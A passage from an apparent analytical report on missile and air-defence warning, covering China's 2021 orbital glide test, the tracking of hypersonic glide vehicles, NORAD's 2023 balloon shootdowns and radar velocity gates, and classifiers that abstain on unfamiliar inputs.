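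- The launch took place on July 27. The missile went once around the world and released a glide vehicle that came down close to a target in China, according to Lau (2023), in *How China projects Hypersonic Capabilities into Space*.
- An American official told Defense One, in *‘It Did Circle the Globe’* (2021), that the missile had indeed circled the globe.
- The flight covered about 40,000 km and lasted more than 100 minutes. These figures come from the Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military, which The War Zone's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light* quotes.
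- The vehicle missed its target by about two dozen miles, according to CSIS's *China Tests Orbital Hypersonic Weapon*, which also mentions a second test on August 13.

The flight's distance and time are consistent with each other. A full low orbit takes about 88 minutes, which left at least 12 minutes for the climb and for a glide at less than orbital speed.

Sensors can measure a flight's path, speed and point of impact, but not its purpose. China said there was no weapon. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on October 18, 2021*, the spokesman Zhao Lijian described a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. Asked whether this was the missile reported in the newspaper, he said, "it's not missile, but a spacecraft". He gave no date for the test. A Chinese state company had announced a flight of a reusable craft on July 16, eleven days before the launch in question, and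 he may have meant that one.

The spaceplane explanation fit part of the flight, because a spaceplane would also ride a rocket into orbit, brake and glide home. But a reusable craft is supposed to land, and American officials described an impact near a target. China also usually announces its Long March rocket launches, and it did not announce this one. A failed landing could explain the impact, but not why the craft released a second object over the South China Sea while flying at more than five times the speed of sound. The War Zone's *China’s Hypersonic Mystery Weapon Released Its Own Payload And Nobody Knows Why* reported the release that November. Even analysts who were confident that the test involved a weapon could not say what the object was for.

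The Financial Times said the test had caught US intelligence by surprise. Ruben Gallego, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that the United States had not seen it coming and had taken a while to confirm it. But Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, had spoken publicly in September about possible Chinese "strikes from space" and had named the old Soviet weapon, though he later said he had meant only that such things were feasible. Officials already knew this type of weapon was possible, so they seem to have been surprised by how far China had got.

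Observers also disagreed about how new the Chinese system was. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that no nation had ever demonstrated such a capability, according to The Washington Times (2022). Others said it was nothing new, because the Soviets had flown fractional orbits in the 1960s. Hudson Institute's *China and Russia’s Hypersonic Weaponry Threatens US Early Warning System* objects that this overlooks the weapon's purpose, which is to defeat the warning system. The historian James Cameron argues in Good Authority's *What did China test in space, exactly, and why?* (2021) that the orbital launch and the glider had both existed separately, but the combination was new.

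Cameron's account fits the warning problem best. The launch and orbit would look much as they did in 1967, so a crew could recognize them from the old description. But while a radar could calculate where the Soviet weapon would land once it had braked, a glider can still turn during its descent.

In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, listed none of these weapons in service and projected that by 2035 China would have 60 and Russia fewer than 12. China's 60 would be about 9% of the 700 intercontinental missiles that the agency expects it to have, and more than three times the Soviet force at its peak. Projections like these can easily be wrong. In 1963 the intelligence agencies called it "extremely hazardous" to estimate Soviet decisions many years ahead, and in 1969 they were unsure about a weapon that was entering service that year.

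### Recognition from tests and recognition during an attack

Analysts described the Soviet orbital weapon two years before they detected a test of it, and they had another 44 months before the first regiment went on duty. They therefore had years to compare explanations, wait for more flights and argue, whereas an officer who first saw the weapon as an anomaly during an attack would have had minutes. Some of their explanations were wrong, including the one in the Moon memo, but nobody died as a result. A radar that could detect the weapon's launch was working by the time the weapon was ready.

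In an attack, the weapon might not have looked like an anomaly either. A single warhead in orbit would have looked like a satellite, and satellite launches are expected. Civilian launches have become more common since then, which makes such a weapon harder to pick out. The main danger here is that a classifier, human or machine, confidently assigns the data to the wrong class, rather than that a rejection rule discards the data as unexplained. Knowing about the weapon from its tests helps because it gives the crew a second explanation to consider, but they still have to choose between the two in minutes.

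How much time analysts get depends largely on whether the attacker has to test in the open. A rocket that circles the Earth is hard to hide. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones hidden in wooden cabins on trucks and driven deep into Russia. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and had prepared for more than a year and a half. The drones were familiar and trucks are everywhere, so the Ukrainians could rehearse without producing anything that a Russian satellite or radar would pick out. The launch point was new, and Russia's defenders had to recognize it during the attack, when the drones were already close to the aircraft. The Japanese torpedo of 1941 was similar, since its makers could test it in their own waters.

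The 1963 estimate warned that the Soviets could already put one or a few nuclear weapons into orbit without prior tests, if they were willing to accept poor accuracy and reliability. An attacker who needs to destroy 40 bomber bases could not rely on such weapons, but they might be good enough for exploding a single bomb over a large city.

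## Hypersonic glide vehicles and trackers built for ballistic arcs

Once a ballistic missile's motors burn out, a computer can predict the rest of its flight. A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket but then descends into the upper atmosphere and glides, and it can turn as it does so. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) warns that U.S. rivals are designing hypersonic weapons that current satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track. Each of these tasks can fail separately. A satellite may detect a glider clearly but lose it in a turn, and a radar crew may misidentify a glider that the radar is tracking accurately.

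### What a ballistic tracker assumes

After burnout, gravity pulls on the warhead and, where there is air, drag slows it. The drag deceleration is

ρv² ÷ 2β,

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the speed and β is the ballistic coefficient, a measure of how well a heavy, slender object cuts through air. A tracker that knows the warhead's position, velocity and β can calculate the whole path and the point of impact.

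A glider adds lift. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a vehicle like the HTV-2, an experimental American glider whose lift is about 2.6 times its drag. If the glider rolls by an angle σ, part of the lift points sideways and pushes it off its course with an acceleration of

2.6 × (ρv² ÷ 2β) × sin σ.

The glider can change σ at any moment, so the tracker can predict only the area the glider might reach, which shrinks as the glider loses speed.

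The ballistic assumptions hold fairly well at first. According to *Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2026), the booster typically carries the glider to an altitude of about 100 km, and small thrusters then correct its path until it reaches denser air. In Tracy and Wright's simulation, the glide starts about 10 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 49 km altitude and 6.1 km/s. A ballistic missile taking the most fuel-efficient path to a target 8,100 km away would climb above 1,000 km.

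### Detecting the glider

Ground radars detect a glider late because it flies low. At an altitude of 40 km its radar horizon is about 710 km away, compared with about 3,750 km for a ballistic missile at the top of its arc. A glider moving at 4 km/s covers 710 km in three minutes.

Satellites have a better view, and the argument made by skeptics of hypersonic weapons relies heavily on this. A glider needs a large booster, whose exhaust is as bright as any other missile's, so infrared satellites should detect the launch. Tracy and Wright also calculated that over intercontinental distances, a ballistic missile on a low path would arrive sooner than a glider. They consider gliders an evolutionary development and think they are unlikely to cut the defender's response time by much.

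They then argued that satellites could also follow most of the glide, because friction with the air makes the vehicle glow in the infrared. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, recalculated the glow with a detailed simulation of the airflow and found it far weaker. The table compares the estimates for a glider at 6 km/s, in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power radiated in a given direction. The Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites date from 1970, and the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) is their successor.

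| Satellites | Estimated detection threshold | Tracy and Wright | Candler and Leyva |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | 20 | 43 | 2.95 |
| SBIRS | 6 | 370 | 22.1 |

Candler and Leyva convincingly correct Tracy and Wright's temperatures for the glider, which implied that it flew with its nose only 5.5 degrees up. At that angle, air would strike the upper surface and heat the side that satellites see, but lift would be only 0.4 times drag, too little to keep the glider in level flight. With the nose 14 degrees up, the upper surface is sheltered from the oncoming air and cooler. Tracy and Wright's heating formula also gave temperatures that were too high.

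The skeptics' case is weaker for the glide than for the launch. Both pairs of researchers still conclude that SBIRS could detect the glider, but the margin falls from about 60 times the threshold to less than 4 times, and the threshold is an outside estimate based on a 2004 study of a hypothetical system similar to SBIRS. Slower gliders are dimmer. In *Hypersonic Weapons*, Wright and Tracy (2023) note that the United States is concentrating on gliders that fly below about Mach 12, partly to limit heating, and that less heating would make them harder for SBIRS to detect.

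### Keeping the track

Suppose that a radar has a good track of a glider and a gate of 300 m either way around each predicted position. The glider then begins a 2 g turn, an acceleration of about 20 m/s² to one side. If the tracker assumes no turn, its error after *t* seconds is ½ × 20 × *t*²:

| Seconds since the turn began | Error in a gentle turn (4 m/s²) | Error in a 2 g turn (20 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
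| 2 | 8 m | 40 m |
| 5 | 50 m | 250 m |
| 10 | 200 m | 1,000 m |
| 20 | 800 m | 4,000 m |

The glider leaves the gate after about 5.5 seconds in the 2 g turn and after about 12 seconds in the gentle one.

A 2 g turn is a hard maneuver for a fast glider. At 6 km/s, the glider needs only about 4 m/s² of lift to stay level because the Earth's surface curves away beneath it, and a 2 g turn takes about five times that much lift. The glider could get the extra lift by raising its nose or dropping into denser air, but it would lose speed. Gentle turns are probably more common during the long glide, and hard turns are easier once the vehicle is slow and low.

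A radar that scans every 5 seconds accepts the first echo after a glider begins a 2 g turn, because the glider is only 250 m off its old course, which is inside the gate. The radar could still lose the glider on the next scan. If the tracker draws a straight line through the last two positions, it predicts that the glider will be 500 m off the old course. The glider will actually be 1,000 m off, and the 500 m error puts its echo outside the gate.

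The simplest remedy is to look more often. This straight-line method's error is the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time between looks, so a radar that looks every 3 seconds would have an error of 180 m and keep the track. The old DSP satellites scan the Earth once every 10 seconds, while the SBIRS-like design in the 2004 study could look every second. But that design locates an object only to within 300 m, so the effect of one second's turning would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. The tracker could follow the glider for several looks before it had good evidence of a turn.

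The other obvious remedy is a wider gate. If the designer triples it to 900 m either way, the volume grows by 3³, or 27 times, and so does the expected number of false returns if they are evenly spread. Suppose that the original gate contains 0.1 false returns per look on average. The chance of at least one is then

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%.

The tripled gate contains an average of 2.7 echoes and has a 93% chance of containing at least one, so the tracker has to choose among several echoes on most looks. It would still miss the glider after 10 seconds of a 2 g turn, when the glider is 1,000 m from its predicted position.

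Lift acts at right angles to the direction of flight, so the gate mainly needs to grow sideways and up and down. Tripling it in only those two directions multiplies its volume by 9 rather than 27, which lowers the chance of a false return to about 59%.

### Running several models at once

Engineers usually handle maneuvering targets by giving the tracker several models of how the target might move. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Guidance Law with Target Input Estimation* (2026) describes the standard method, called *interacting multiple models*. Between one look and the next, the tracker takes four steps:

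1. It gives each model a starting estimate that blends the previous estimates of all the models, allowing for the chance that the target has switched from one kind of motion to another.
2. Each model predicts where the target will be, and the tracker corrects the prediction with the new echo.
3. It raises the weight of the models that predicted the echo well and lowers the weight of the others.
4. It averages the models' estimates by weight.

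Suppose a tracker has models for straight flight, a 2 g turn to the left and a 2 g turn to the right. It was sure that the glider was flying straight, and it allows a 5% chance that each turn began since the last look, 5 seconds ago. Its predictions have a standard error of 100 m. An echo then arrives 250 m to the right. The fit of a model *z* standard errors from the echo is e^(−z²/2), and its new weight is the old weight times the fit, scaled so that the weights add up to 100%:

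| Model | Weight before | Distance from the echo | Fit | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 90% | 250 m | 0.044 | 44% |
| Right turn | 5% | 0 m | 1 | 56% |
| Left turn | 5% | 500 m | 0.000004 | about 0% |

If the next echo favors the right turn by the same margin, its weight rises to 97%.

Each of the three models can have its own gate, extending 300 m either way from its prediction, which takes up much less volume than one large gate. If 10 seconds pass between looks, the three gates are 1,000 m apart and together have three times the volume of one. A single gate wide enough to reach the turning glider would have more than 27 times the volume of one 300 m gate if it grew in every direction.

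Interceptor researchers use similar methods with very few models. *Unified Estimation-Guidance Framework Based on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2026) allows the target two possible acceleration commands and represents its position by a set of weighted guesses. The designer also adjusts how much random disturbance the tracker allows for. A higher allowance makes the tracker more tolerant of motion that neither command describes, but less precise.

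### When every model is wrong

The method works well for motion that falls between its models. After 5 seconds of a 1 g turn, for example, the glider is 125 m from both the straight and right-turn predictions, and a blend of the two can follow it.

A tracker that combines several motion models works badly when the target's motion falls outside the range they cover. Suppose the glider in the example makes a 4 g turn to the right, so that the echo arrives 500 m off the old course. The right-turn model is wrong by 250 m, the straight model by 500 m and the left-turn model by 750 m. After scaling, the right-turn model has a weight of 99.8%, much higher than the 56% it had when it was exactly right, because the weights only compare the models with one another. On the next look, the echo will be about 500 m from the right-turn prediction and outside its gate.

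There is evidence of the problem before the tracker scales the weights. Multiplying each model's old weight by its fit and adding the results gives 0.090 for the 2 g turn but 0.0022 for the 4 g turn, about 40 times lower. A designer could have the tracker report such low totals, but a stray echo from something else would also produce them.

Another option is to add a model that assumes very little about the target's motion. Suppose it predicts straight flight with a standard error of 1,000 m and starts with the same 5% weight as the right-turn model. Because it spreads its probability over ten times the distance, its fit is only about 0.1 even for echoes close to its prediction, so a specific model easily outweighs it when that model is right. For the echo at 500 m, its fit is 0.088, twice that of the right-turn model, so it gets twice the weight. Adding this model lets the tracker keep the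 target under consideration without knowing how it is moving, but the model's gate has to be large and will collect many false returns.

More elaborate trackers change their list of models during the flight. This could be useful for a glider, since the turns it can make depend on its speed and altitude. Other researchers use machine learning. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) combines three types of neural network to predict the path, and *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (2026) concerns learning to estimate how quickly the target's acceleration is changing. Outside researchers are unlikely to have radar tracks of Chinese or Russian gliders, so a network of this kind may depend on simulated flights that reflect the designer's expectations as much as a hand-written model would.

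Physics limits how unusual a glide vehicle's motion can be. The vehicle has no engine, so every turn reduces its speed and range, and its structure can withstand only so much force. Tracker designers are much better off choosing motion models that cover everything the vehicle could physically do than copying the maneuvers seen in tests, but they still have to guess the performance of a vehicle they have not examined.

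### Identifying the glider

A warning crew cannot distinguish a glider from a ballistic missile by its exhaust if both use the same booster. The difference appears when the glider levels off in the atmosphere. Until then, software that treats it as a ballistic missile will calculate the wrong impact point. In Tracy and Wright's simulation, the glider reenters the atmosphere after about 3,000 km, so the calculated point would be thousands of kilometers short of the target.

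Officers who relied on the impact point predicted from a ballistic arc might track a missile correctly but dismiss it as a test because it seemed to be heading for empty ocean. Radars along the usual route would not reveal the mistake if the glider passed below their horizon.

A glider's glow could help identify it. A warhead coasting through space is cold, usually below 300 K, whereas a glider stays hot for many minutes while flying nearly level, which few natural objects do. But software designed to detect the bright, rising exhaust of a rocket may discard a dimmer, level object as clutter unless it also has a description of a glider.

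### Tracking satellites in late 2026

In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had about 600 boosted hypersonic weapons and Russia 200 to 300. It projected that China would have 4,000 and Russia 1,000 by 2035. These figures combine gliders with aeroballistic missiles, which maneuver but follow a partly ballistic path, so the number of gliders is smaller. The agency thought China might already have deployed a conventionally armed glider able to reach Alaska.

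The American response is a large group of low-orbit satellites run by the Pentagon's Space Development Agency. They are closer to the target than SBIRS, but each sees a given area for only about 10 minutes. A single satellite produces a two-dimensional track, which gives the object's position in the image, its motion and its brightness. Ground computers must combine views from several satellites at different angles to calculate a three-dimensional path. According to GAO, the satellites' speed also makes it harder to separate a target from the background.

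Tests so far have been limited. The agency planned for its first demonstration satellites to find hypersonic weapons without being told where to look and to send the tracks to the ground through other satellites. It later replaced this plan with a series of smaller demonstrations, including one in which the satellites followed a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight. In June 2024, two Missile Defense Agency satellites observed a hypersonic test flight from Virginia (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*). The Missile Defense Agency at first said only that the sensors had collected data. The flight was American, so the data were a poor test of whether the system would recognize a foreign glider with a different shape and flight path.

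The first operational group will have 28 tracking satellites and 126 that relay data. DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following months-long pause, tech issues* (2026) reported in July that launches had resumed after nine months of hardware and software problems, and that all four launches of tracking satellites were still to come. The next launch, on October 10, carried 21 more relay satellites. Turner (2026), in *SpaceX Launches 21 Satellites in Vandenberg Launch After Delay*, says the group should begin operating in 2027. GAO reports that full capability depends on two more groups, the last of which will not begin launching until 2029.

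Wright and Tracy doubt that the new satellites are essential for defense. They would prioritize better interceptors, because ground and ship radars should detect the shorter-range gliders early enough for interceptors to engage them. Their argument is reasonable for protecting a ship or a base but weaker for strategic warning. A few minutes of radar tracking may be enough to fire an interceptor, but it leaves a national command center very little time to work out what is coming and where it is going.

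## The 2023 balloon: what happened when NORAD loosened its radar filters

In late January 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted into North American airspace. It crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. The episode led NORAD to relax a rule that had kept slow objects, such as balloons, off its operators' screens. Fighters shot down three more objects between February 10 and 12. Militaries rarely relax a rejection rule in public, so this is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the drawbacks of doing so.

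### Velocity gates

On the evening of February 12, General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, told reporters that radars filter their data by speed, using settings called *velocity gates* (transcript in Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). He said that if operators looked at everything from zero speed up to about 100 (he gave no units), they would see far more information, most of it clutter. A velocity gate applies the same limits to everything the radar detects, unlike the position gate that failed at Dhahran, which moved with each target.

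A radar can measure speed from the change in frequency between the pulse it sends and the echo that returns. The change is 2*v* ÷ λ, where *v* is the target's speed toward or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 23 cm, typical of long-range air surveillance radars, an airliner flying straight at the radar at 250 m/s shifts the echo by about 2,200 hertz. A hill doesn't shift it. A balloon drifting at 20 m/s shifts it by about 170 hertz, much the same as a flock of birds or wind-blown rain. If the balloon drifts at 80 degrees to the beam, its speed toward the radar is only 3.5 m/s, which makes its echo even more like the ground's.

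A gate that removes everything slower than 30 m/s therefore removes most of the clutter and nearly every balloon. This was a sensible tradeoff for a network built to find bombers. In testimony to Canada's Parliament published by openparliament.ca, Alain Pelletier, NORAD's deputy commander, said that NORAD had set its sensors for long-range aircraft and had worked on detecting cruise missiles. He said the gate separated objects from "just radar anomalies".

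### Did the gates cause the earlier misses?

At least four Chinese balloons had come near or over the United States before, three during the Trump administration and one early in the Biden administration. VanHerck admitted on February 6 that NORAD had not detected them. He called this a "domain awareness gap" and said intelligence agencies had identified the balloons afterwards by other means (Department of Defense transcript, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, 2023).

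The velocity gates are an obvious possible reason the earlier balloons were missed, but nobody has published evidence that they were responsible. There could be several other reasons. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Chinese balloons were spotted near U.S. bases during Trump era*, the earlier balloons were smaller and stayed only briefly in US airspace, and officials thought some could jam radar. Some of the sightings were near Hawaii and Guam, thousands of miles from the radar chain across northern Canada and Alaska, so changing the filters on those radars would not have detected those balloons.

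The newspaper also reports that intelligence officials first classed the balloons as "unidentified aerial phenomena". Myre (2023), in *This wasn’t the first Chinese balloon over the US*, adds that reports of the incursions apparently never got far up the chain of command. So somebody had noticed at least some of these balloons without recognizing what they were. Looser radar filters would not have corrected that failure of discrimination.

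The 2023 balloon is weak evidence against blaming the gates. VanHerck told the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command*, 2023) that intelligence officials alerted him on January 27 and that his radars detected the balloon the next day near St. Matthew Island, Alaska. By his account, NORAD adjusted the gates because of what it learned about slow targets from this balloon, so the old settings had probably not hidden it completely. But the balloon was up to 200 feet tall and carried a payload the size of a small airliner, and the operators knew it was coming. They might still have missed a smaller balloon if they had received no warning.

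If NORAD kept unfiltered radar data from the days of the earlier flights, engineers could test this directly by running the data through the old gates and the new ones. VanHerck said that NORAD had gone back and managed to "reconstruct" some high-altitude balloons, but he did not say what data it used.

NORAD could have changed the gates sooner. VanHerck had known about the Chinese balloon program since August 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and officials briefed Congress that month. When asked why he had not changed the gates earlier, he said he had not seen a need to. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said the earlier balloons had been understood mostly in retrospect, and the 2023 balloon was different because it crossed the whole country.

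### The object over Lake Huron

The first of the three later objects came down off northern Alaska on February 10 and the second over Canada's Yukon Territory on February 11. The third took longest to deal with. VanHerck gave this account of it, in Eastern time:

- February 11, 4:45 p.m. Radar detected something in Canada, about 70 miles north of the US border. It was not in contact with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian air traffic, so VanHerck sent F-15 fighters from Oregon to look.
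- 6:00 p.m. The object crossed the border into Montana.
- 7:04 p.m. The fighters arrived, with less than an hour of light left. They had no data link to the ground radars, which could have pointed their sensors at the object.
- Sunset. The pilots had found nothing, and the radar operators had lost the track too. NORAD called the contact an anomaly.
- Overnight. An intermittent contact appeared farther east, heading for Wisconsin.
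- February 12. Other fighters found an object near Lake Michigan and followed it. That afternoon an F-16 shot it down over Lake Huron with a heat-seeking missile.

VanHerck thought the two contacts were probably the same object but could not confirm it. The distance fits, since a single object would have covered the roughly 2,000 km from northern Montana to Lake Huron in about 22 hours, or at 90 km/h, which is an ordinary wind speed at its altitude of 20,000 feet.

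"Anomaly" was an accurate label for the contact on the evening of February 11, but people could easily have taken it to mean that nothing was there. The pilots' failure to find an object was poor evidence of that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the contact had a 50% chance of being real, and that pilots would find so small an object at dusk only 20% of the time. Their failure would then lower the chance that it was real from 50% to 44%. NORAD may have mistaken a few balloons for birds in earlier years. VanHerck said that fighters had gone up after unexplained contacts for years, and that NORAD had attributed some of them to birds or weather.

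The fighter pilots who did reach the object could not determine what it was either. *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes cockpit recordings in which one pilot says he wouldn't really call it a balloon, and later a pilot decides to call it one. They were flying at hundreds of miles an hour past a small, almost stationary object.

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), spokesman John Kirby said officials had checked all three objects and found no threat to people on the ground, no signals, no propulsion and nobody on board. President Biden ordered the shootdowns anyway, because the objects were low enough to endanger airliners and because officials could not rule out surveillance. The danger to airliners was specific to these objects, but the possibility of surveillance applies to almost anything unidentified,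 so a filter that lets through more unidentified objects will also give officials more reasons to shoot.

### What the objects were

Four days after the last shootdown, Biden said that all three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers, and that nothing connected them to China's program or to surveillance by any other country (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023).

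The evidence since then mostly supports him. CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron* reported that debris found on the lake's shore in March 2023 included a module from a company that sells weather equipment, though the police were unsure that it came from the object. A Canadian air force report suggested that the object was a weather balloon launched from Michigan. In May 2026 the Pentagon released infrared video of the shootdown. Trevithick writes that it shows a roughly spherical object, with a line hanging below it, bursting like a balloon. Sean Kirkpatrick, who used to run the Pentagon's office for unidentified objects, said that spring that all three objects were balloons. Who owned them is less certain. A Canadian general told The War Zone in 2026 that one of the two northern objects was a white balloon from "either research or a state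 actor".

The Yukon object may have been K9YO-15, a silvery hobby balloon 32 inches wide. The Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, an amateur radio club, had launched it near Chicago the previous October. According to Scientific American's *Did the Pentagon Shoot Down a Harmless Ham Radio Balloon?* (2023), it cost less than $15 and carried 10 grams of equipment. The club lost contact with it near the Alaska-Yukon border on the day of the shootdown, during its seventh trip around the world.

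This could be a coincidence, since a tiny solar-powered transmitter can stop working for many reasons. But hobbyists launch only a few hundred such balloons a year, and about one in seven of those aloft is over North America at any time. If 300 a year eventually disappear, one disappears over North America every eight or nine days, so it would be unusual for an unrelated balloon to vanish in the same area and on the same day as the shootdown. MPR News (2023) reported that the club itself said it was too soon to conclude that its balloon had been shot down.

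### Filters, attention and orders to shoot

Officials gave two reasons for the sudden run of detections. VanHerck cited the adjusted radar gates and "a heightened alert to look for this information". Dalton said only that the radar changes might "at least partly" explain the increase. Biden said there was no evidence that more objects were in the sky.

The two causes are hard to separate because NORAD changed both at about the same time. The best public numbers come from *Unidentified Aerial Phenomena (UAP)* (Charette, 2023), a secret memo to Canada's prime minister. NORAD numbers every object that it cannot immediately identify, restarting the count each year, and most turn out to be harmless. The Alaska object, detected on February 9, was number 20, and the Yukon object, shot down two days later, was number 23.

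Twenty objects in the first 40 days of the year is one every two days. At that rate NORAD would expect one more by February 11, and it had three. If detections came at random, the chance of three or more would be

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 8%.

So there may have been a real jump, but three objects are too few to be sure. The first 20 also include some from early February, when NORAD may already have changed the gates, so the normal rate could have been lower and the jump larger. We also can't tell from these numbers whether any jump came from more sensitive radar or more attentive operators.

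The change to the filters seems to have been modest. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that they "were turned off", but VanHerck said that NORAD had adjusted some of them. Weather services worldwide launch nearly 1,000 balloons a day. If the radars had begun reporting every slow object, operators would have been overwhelmed, yet VanHerck said on February 12 that he was tracking nothing else. Either the adjusted filters still removed most balloons or operators quickly recognized the ones that got through.

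The gates and the extra attention only partly explain the shootdowns. NORAD had investigated unexplained contacts for years, but VanHerck believed it had never before fired on anything over the United States. The biggest change was in how the government handled objects that stayed unidentified. After a week of criticism over the Chinese balloon, it was much less willing to let one drift past.

The cost of that decision was small by military standards. The Washington Examiner's *Unsatisfying answers about possibly ‘benign balloons’ leave congressional critics frustrated* put the price of one missile at $380,000, over 25,000 times the price of the hobby balloon, not counting the fighters, tankers and searches. Nobody was hurt. The looser gates are not known to have revealed a real threat, but three harmless objects are too few to show that threats are rare. Even if 60% of the objects revealed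 by the new gates were threats, three in a row would be harmless about 6% of the time.

### Sensors and filters since 2023

NORAD does not publish its gate settings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2023 adjustments are still in place. The rules for responding seem to have changed, however. Biden ordered "sharper rules" for telling risky objects from harmless ones, and kept them classified so that nobody could design objects to evade them. In February 2024, NORAD fighters intercepted a small balloon over Utah and let it go after judging that it could not maneuver and posed no threat. It was later found to be a hobby balloon.

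New sensors have been slower to arrive. The northern radar chain dates from 1986 to 1992 (Schogol, 2023, *How balloon encounters revealed gaps in NORAD’s warning system*). The United States has funded four over-the-horizon radars to help replace it, and Canada planned two. VanHerck told the Senate in March 2023 that fielding them would take 8 to 10 years, or perhaps 4 to 5 with extra money, so 2027 at the earliest. They should give much earlier warning of cruise missiles but may help less with balloons, because this kind of radar receives very strong echoes from land and sea and relies on a target's speed to distinguish it from them.

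Small drones are a harder problem than balloons. A ground radar has a line of sight to a balloon at an altitude of 18 km from up to about 480 km away, but to a drone at 100 m from only about 36 km. Loosening a distant radar's filters cannot reveal a drone below its horizon, so each base needs its own sensors. Near the ground, those sensors also pick up birds and cars moving at speeds similar to a drone's. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia night after night, and officials could not determine who was operating them. VanHerck's successor, Gregory Guillot, told the Senate in early 2025 that the military had recorded about 350 drone detections over some 100 bases in the previous year. Trevithick wrote in May 2026 that questions remained about how the military responds to drones, despite years of work.

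### How far the lesson carries to missile warning

NORAD first detected the Lake Huron object about 22 hours before shooting it down. It lost the object, found it again and sent aircraft twice, but still did not know what it had shot down. An intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes, and no pilot can fly alongside to look at it. With a looser filter in missile warning, officers would receive unexplained events that they could check only with other sensors and by telephone.

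The consequences of a mistake also differ. Shooting down a hobby balloon by mistake wastes a missile, so the government could reasonably act on "couldn't rule it out". A false missile alarm could do far more harm, so the limited harm from the 2023 errors is a poor guide to how loose a missile warning filter should be.

NORAD's slowness to change the gates is more relevant. It had known about the balloon program for about five months but changed the settings only after a balloon appeared over Alaska. The United States lost some secrets at most by waiting for a clear example of a surveillance balloon, but the first clear example of a new missile might be the attack itself. Operators should therefore adjust filters when intelligence about a new weapon arrives.

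The burden of a looser setting depends on who has to handle the extra events. In the early 1980s NORAD's duty officers held thousands of routine conferences a year. A few hundred more would only have taken up their time and perhaps tried their patience, as long as the rules for alerting the president stayed just as strict.

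## Classifiers that abstain or flag unfamiliar inputs, and how they fail

NORAD's velocity gates applied the same speed limit to everything the radars detected. A machine-learning classifier can be more selective, because it compares many features of an event with thousands of labelled examples. But a standard classifier always chooses one of the classes in its training data, so it would label a new weapon as something familiar. The two main remedies are *abstention*, in which the classifier assigns no label if its confidence is too low, and *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which tries to flag unfamiliar inputs. Both can miss a new weapon or reject a familiar missile that looks slightly different from usual.

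### When to abstain

Most classifiers calculate a number called a *logit* for each class and convert the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

probability of class *k* = e^(logit of *k*) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all classes.

The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain, in papers of 1957 and 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the modern version. A wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and abstaining costs *c*. If the top class has probability *p*, assigning that label costs 1 − *p* on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

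1 − *p* > *c*.

If *c* is 0.2, the classifier should label an event when its confidence is 85% and abstain when it is 75%.

In missile warning, a miss and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Let *p* now be the probability of an attack, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Reporting an attack costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and reporting nothing costs *pM*, so abstaining is cheapest when

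*c* ÷ *M* < *p* < 1 − *c* ÷ *F*.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss, and 0.01 to asking an officer to look. The classifier should then abstain whenever *p*, the probability of an attack, is between 0.01% and 99%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This can help if engineers have labelled examples from which to set the thresholds, but not with a new weapon, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for an unknown one.

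Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs that could belong to more than one known class, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs unlike any training example. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well but can fail badly on novelty. Suppose a classifier separates missiles from satellite launches only by their final speed. At 7.4 km/s it is evenly split and abstains, and each extra km/s adds 10 to the satellite logit relative to the missile logit. It is 98% confident of a satellite at 7.8 km/s and more than 99.9999% confident at 9 km/s, which might be faster than anything in its training data.

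Engineers can instead put a separate novelty filter in front of the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any classifier and saves computing time, but often performs worse because it does not account for the classifier's mistakes. If the system discards whatever the filter stops, the filter is a rejection rule, like a radar's gate.

### Coverage and selective risk

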